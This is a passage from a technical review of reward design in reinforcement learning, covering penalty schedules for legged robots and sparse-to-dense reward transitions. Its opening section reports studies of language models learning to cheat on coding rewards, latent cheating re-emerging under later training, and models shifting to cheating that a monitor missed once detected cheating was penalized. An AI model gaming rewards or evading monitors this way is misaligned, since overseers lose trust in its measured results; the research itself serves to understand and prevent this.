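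Jose and Stastny found a similar pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 103 coding problems, with five runs per condition. Misbehavior on other tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misbehavior stayed about as low as in models that did not cheat. What a model learns from an exploit can therefore depend on how the prompt describes it. These models were tested while cheating still earned reward, so the results don't show what would remain after a change of reward.

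In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a tendency to cheat can survive without being visible. They trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions to arithmetic puzzles written as code, of which about 1.2% cheated. Afterward the models almost never cheated. But when the models began reinforcement learning with a reward that cheating could satisfy, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one reached a rate of 96%. Without the imitation stage, the same models did not learn to cheat. One model with 8 billion parameters did not learn to cheat even after imitating the cheating solutions.

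An exploit rate near zero therefore does not prove that the exploit is gone, and it may return if later training rewards it again.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to suppress cheating in the most susceptible model. They gave a reward of 1 for an honest solution, 0 for a failure and 1 − p for cheating, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating fell below 20% and the rate of honest solutions recovered, even though cheating could still bring more reward than an honest attempt. At p = 0.25, for example, cheating brings more reward on average for any problem the model solves honestly less than 75% of the time.

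Annealing corresponds to p = 1, where cheating earns no more than any other failure. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this setting because it would require a perfect check of every answer. They also applied the penalties from the start of reinforcement learning, before cheating had become common, so the experiment mainly tested prevention. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best. The model then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

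Some of the tendency to cheat carried over to other coding tasks. On a standard set of programming problems, the original model cheated in 3% of its passing solutions, compared with 38% after training on the puzzles. Penalizing cheating in the puzzles lowered that rate to as little as 15%.

Training a model on a better response may work better than just no longer training it on a bad one. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a language model on a mixture of ordinary conversations and bad medical advice. A second model judged 28.5% of its coherent answers to other questions to be misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice before training only lowered the rate to 26.8%, but replacing the same examples with correct advice lowered it to 19.5%. In a version with examples of cheating, replacement reduced a cheating score by 21 points more than deletion did, just short of the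 threshold Epifano had set in advance.

Epifano also tried to repair models after they had learned the bad advice. A short round of training on correct medical answers reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. This training used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and each result averages only three seeds. Still, training on ordinary conversations resembles training after annealing in that it no longer encourages the old behavior but doesn't teach a replacement.

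Penalties have a weakness that annealing does not. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a monitor detected some of the ways models could cheat but missed others. When trained with a penalty for detected cheating, the models came to cheat at a high rate in the ways the monitor missed. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence of unlearning unless the researcher can measure the true reward.

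### How far this carries over to robots

Language models have usually learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, possibly including the idea of cheating. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that represent three concepts, one of them taking a shortcut. It compared these patterns in the original model, a model trained without an opportunity to cheat and a model trained with an opportunity to cheat. The patterns were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Training may have changed how often the model used a concept it already had. A robot arm that starts from random weights has no such concept, so if it learns to hover near a cup, that particular movement is more likely to persist after the reward changes than a general tendency to cheat.

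Language models are an easier case in one respect, because earlier learning also gives them more successes that don't rely on exploits. According to the formula for the drawer task, an exploit shrinks only as the success rate rises, so a model that already solves many problems can lose an exploit that a robot with no successes would keep.

Researchers also often penalize a language model's cheating, while annealing only stops rewarding an exploit. The difference matters a lot when the agent never succeeds. If the arm loses a point for hovering near the cup, every other failure scores higher than hovering, and the arm can learn to stop even if it never lifts the cup. Annealing doesn't make other failures score higher than hovering, so success at suppressing cheating with penalties is poor evidence that annealing would remove an exploit from a robot.

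Language models may also retain something broader than a single exploit, as the cheating on unfamiliar coding tasks suggests. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found another general effect in three simulated environments, where ordinary reinforcement learning made language models more likely to keep taking actions suited to an old task after the researchers replaced it with a new one. Training that included altered tasks reduced the problem. It is not known whether robots develop similarly general tendencies, but the question is becoming more relevant as more robots start from pretrained networks. The arm in the drawer experiments, for example, had learned from demonstrations before it received any reward.

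Developers of language models already change rewards during training, which could provide better evidence. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during one training run, some of which had leaked answers to the model. If developers recorded how often a model used each loophole before and after fixing it, they could measure how quickly the exploits disappeared. They would still need to compare the model with a fresh learner to find out whether the exploits had lasting effects.

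## The reverse order: adding reward terms as training goes on

Some researchers recommend the opposite of annealing, which is to start with few reward terms and add more as the agent improves.

Designers of walking robots argue that penalties for effort and rough movement discourage an untrained robot from moving at all, so it should learn to do the task first and to do it gracefully later. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even helpful dense rewards can come too early, because an agent that gets them from the start may settle for short-term gains before it knows its surroundings. They compare the agent to a toddler, who explores freely before pursuing particular goals.

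Only the toddler argument conflicts with annealing. Penalties on a robot's movement are usually part of the true reward, because the designer wants smooth and efficient motion for its own sake. An agent that gets these penalties late therefore still finishes training on the true reward, as it would with annealing.

### Penalties that grow

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained the ANYmal robot in simulation to walk at a commanded speed. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on joint torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high.

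In an invented example, a robot earns 0.2 per step for standing still, 0.5 for stumbling along and 1 for walking well, before penalties. The penalties subtract 0.8 for stumbling, 0.4 for walking well and nothing for standing. Walking well then scores highest, at 0.6, but a beginner has to stumble first, and stumbling scores −0.3, which is worse than the 0.2 for standing. With the penalties at 30% of their strength, stumbling scores 0.26, which is better than standing, so each small improvement raises the score.

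Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a factor k that starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration by the rule

k ← k^0.997.

After j iterations, k equals 0.3 raised to the power 0.997ʲ.

| Iteration | Penalty factor k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The factor approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the example, stumbling becomes worse than standing still once k passes 0.375, after about 68 iterations, so the robot has to improve its gait by then. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend setting the starting value of k by watching whether the robot tends to stand still in the first hundred iterations. They did not scale the costs that define the task, such as the error in the robot's speed.

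A perfect learner would gain nothing from this schedule, because raising the weight on the penalties can never improve the best policy's performance on the task, as the earlier proof about weighted rewards showed. The schedule helps only because real learners improve in small steps.

The trained robot reached 1.5 meters per second, 25% above its previous record, and used less torque than the best existing controller when following commands. These results reflect the whole system, including a learned model of the robot's motors, without which the robot could not take a single step. The evidence for increasing the penalties during training is mainly the observation that robots otherwise stood still.

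The robot may learn a jerky gait while the penalties are light, so the method also depends on unlearning it. As the penalties grow, that gait loses more reward at every step, which steadily pushes training away from it. Annealing does not provide this steady pressure against an exploit of the shaped reward.

Later projects use the same idea. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes robots that learned to stand still, and slowly raises the penalty factor from 0 to 1. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, starts its penalties at zero and ties them to a difficulty level. The level rises when a robot completes at least 10 stages of its task in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5. A robot that begins to fail therefore gets lighter penalties again, whereas the factor in Hwangbo and colleagues'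 rule keeps rising either way. *Shape Your Body* (2026), on robots with different body shapes, lists 19 penalties and includes a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1 in its reward.

### Learning the task before the manner

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested the idea across many tasks. They divided the reward into a task part and a behavior part, which covers qualities such as smoothness and low effort:

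r = (1 − w) × r_task + w × r_behavior.

The agent trains with w = 0 until it has learned the task, and then w rises to a target value. The task part of the reward may include progress rewards, but these stay until the end of training, so this method adds terms without annealing any.

The preferred rule switches when the task reward plateaus, meaning that the slope of a trend line fitted to recent task reward has stayed close to zero for ten checks. The task reward must also exceed 1.5 times that of a random policy, because the trend is also flat before an agent begins to learn. Two other rules switched at a fixed threshold, either in the task reward or in a measure of how well the policy maximizes the critic's estimates. On a task with a swimming fish, agents never reached these thresholds, so they never received the behavior reward.

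The exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well than switching later, but still better than using the full reward from the start. Changing w abruptly worked about as well as changing it gradually, though longer transitions did slightly better.

To keep stored rewards up to date, the replay buffer holds the two parts separately, as suggested earlier for annealing.

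| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 simulated control tasks, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Mobile robot, average over three weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 robot-arm tasks, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

On the control tasks, the total reward rose only from 0.637 to 0.690. Since both parts had equal weight, the average behavior reward must have been 0.855 for agents trained on the full reward and 0.786 for the two-stage agents. The first group moved more smoothly but did less of the task. Each condition used three random seeds.

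In an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), Freitag, Ceder and colleagues found that two stages helped most on tasks that the agent could learn without penalties but not with them. The two stages made little difference when the reward had no penalties, or when the agent could not learn the task even without them. For a mobile robot, the team left out a collision penalty altogether because it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

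The two versions differ on what carries the benefit from one stage to the next. In the 2024 experiments, erasing the networks' weights at the switch seriously hurt performance, while emptying the replay buffer had little effect. In 2026, agents with erased networks became unstable but soon recovered. One likely reason is that the 2024 agents got the full reward immediately after the switch, while in 2026 w rose from zero over 200,000 steps, which gave the agents time to relearn the task under light penalties. Some of the tasks also differed, and the 2026 test used only two seeds.

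A learned skill can also disappear when the new terms are weighted too heavily. At w = 0.75, where the behavior part has three times the weight of the task part, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to almost zero with either method. The first stage is the same for every target weight, so these agents had probably learned the tasks as well as those that reached 97.6% at w = 0.25. They lost that skill once the reward discouraged it, which may have been correct if doing nothing was the best policy under that reward.

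Results elsewhere are mixed. Freitag and colleagues report that Leyendecker and colleagues successfully trained robots for assembly work by increasing constraint weights as the success rate improved, but that Pathare and colleagues found a three-stage reward for autonomous trucks largely ineffective.

### Sparse rewards before dense ones

Park and colleagues support their toddler comparison with Edward Tolman's experiments on rats in mazes. By their account, rats that first explored without food and found it only later did better than rats that had received food throughout. The early exploration let the rats form a map of the maze.

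To test the idea on artificial agents, Park and colleagues compared sparse rewards, dense rewards, a switch from sparse to dense, and a switch from dense to sparse. They tried three switching times, all in the first 40% of training and usually much earlier. The table gives final scores, with results for the three switching times listed from earliest to latest. Each task has its own scale.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
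|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 |
| Moving a pole's tip to a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Finding an object in a playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 |

The best sparse-to-dense result beat every alternative in all four tasks, but it was picked from three switching times, while dense-only training had only one setting. With the robot arm, the two earlier switches brought almost no gain over dense rewards alone. The playroom maze result is more convincing because all three switching times beat dense rewards alone.

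The robot arm's zeros are weak evidence against annealing, because they probably show only that the dense reward ended too soon. It lasted for 1,000 to 3,000 of 25,000 episodes, or at most 1.5 million steps, compared with about 205 million for Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers. An arm trained only on the sparse reward also scored zero, so an arm was very unlikely to succeed by chance, and one that lost the dense reward early had nothing to learn from. The Dense2Sparse arms that did well after a similar switch had a touching task that could be learned from the sparse reward alone.

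If the arm almost never reached the target in the sparse phase, the sparse reward itself taught it very little. The sparse-to-dense order may have helped because the arm moved in varied ways before the dense reward narrowed its behavior. This explanation fits a result from Park and colleagues, who found that more random behavior before the switch improved results in a navigation task based on the video game Doom. A direct test would compare sparse-to-dense training with random exploration for the same period followed by training on dense rewards.

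A sparse phase can also last too long. In another version of the Doom task, the success rates for the three switching times were 57%, 78% and 0%. Agents given the full dense reward from the start also scored 0%.

### Whether the dense reward was potential-based

Park and colleagues define their dense reward as the change in a potential that rises as the agent approaches its goal. With such a reward, the order can affect how well the agent learns but not which policy is best. However, the dense rewards described for some tasks do not fit this definition.

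In the Doom task with two objects, the agent gets 5 points for coming within 100 units of the target and 10 for reaching it. With a potential-based reward, the agent would lose the 5 points if it left the area. Without that deduction, it could collect them again by leaving and returning.

A diagram of a 10-by-10 grid shows rewards of 6, 9 and 12 on the squares around a goal worth 50. If the agent receives these rewards each time it enters a square, moving back and forth between a square worth 12 and one worth 9 earns 54 in five steps, more than reaching the goal. In the code published with the earlier paper, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, the dense reward function receives only the new state, but a difference in potential depends on both the old and new states.

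These departures do not always matter. In the mazes, an agent near the goal earns 0.001 for each step closer, and the reward is "withdrawn" when it retreats. Even if retreating carries no penalty, moving back and forth forever is worth only about 0.05 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

The "sparse" reward in the spacecraft task is the game's standard one, which already gives points for approaching the landing pad, slowing down and touching the ground with each leg. This explains why agents trained with only the sparse reward did as well as agents trained with only the dense one. The task is therefore weak evidence about how to start training when success is rare.

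Where the dense reward does distort the task, training that ends on it keeps the distortion, unlike annealing.

### The claim about flatter minima

Park and colleagues also argue that going from sparse to dense rewards leads to flatter minima. A minimum is a setting of the network's weights at which the training loss is lowest among nearby settings, and it is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Some research links flat minima to better performance in new situations. Park and colleagues measure sharpness, the largest increase in loss from a weight change of limited size, so lower values mean a flatter minimum.

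In the spacecraft task, the best sparse-to-dense agents had an average sharpness of 7.5, compared with 8.7 for dense rewards alone and 9.0 for sparse rewards alone. The variation between runs was larger than these differences. The other two switching times gave averages of 27 and 1,232, so switching from sparse to dense rewards does not reliably produce a flat minimum.

With the robot arm, the agents that received only sparse rewards never succeeded, yet they had the flattest minimum, with a sharpness of 0.09. The best sparse-to-dense agents had a sharpness of 0.61. Park and colleagues suggest that the failed agents' learning had stalled, which can make sharpness artificially low. If so, a low value can mean either a robust policy or no learning.

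Another weakness of the comparison is that agents that finish on different rewards have losses on different scales, because the loss in these experiments includes the critic's estimates of future reward. The fairest comparison is between sparse-to-dense and dense-only agents, which finish on the same reward. For the robot arm, their sharpness was 0.61 and 0.67, a small difference compared with the gap in their scores.

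### Removing guidance while adding penalties

Progress rewards help an agent find success, while penalties can stop it from trying. A designer can therefore reduce one and increase the other during the same training run:

r = R + λF − kP,

where P is the penalty, λ falls to 0 and k rises to 1. Suppose a robot gets a true reward of 1 for reaching a target. Stumbling halfway there earns a progress reward of 0.5 and costs 0.8 in penalties. Walking there smoothly earns a progress reward of 1 and costs 0.4. The table compares their scores, without discounting.

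| Behavior | λ = 0, k = 0.3 | λ = 1, k = 1 | λ = 1, k = 0.3 | λ = 0, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumbling halfway | −0.24 | −0.30 | 0.26 | −0.80 |
| Walking to the target | 0.88 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 0.60 |

Walking is the best policy in every column. But stumbling beats standing still only when the robot has both a progress reward and light penalties, so it needs both until it can walk.

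The penalties also affect when the designer can safely remove the progress reward. At λ = 0, a clumsy attempt that incurs a penalty of 0.8k is worth making only if its chance of success is above 0.8k, which is 24% at k = 0.3 and 80% at k = 1. The earlier estimate of 9% for a batch of 32 episodes assumed that failed attempts incur no penalty. It is therefore safer to increase the penalties after the robot succeeds often, or after its movements have come to incur only small penalties.

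Light penalties may also fail to protect a policy early in training if the learner normalizes its advantages. When every attempt fails and λ is zero, normalization cancels k, as it did the shaping weight earlier. Starting k at exactly zero, as the Solo12 project does, avoids this.

When Rudin and colleagues removed the direction reward from their target-reaching robots, they kept the penalties on movement, including one on foot acceleration. They relied on the penalty for waiting to discourage the robots from doing nothing, instead of starting the movement penalties small.
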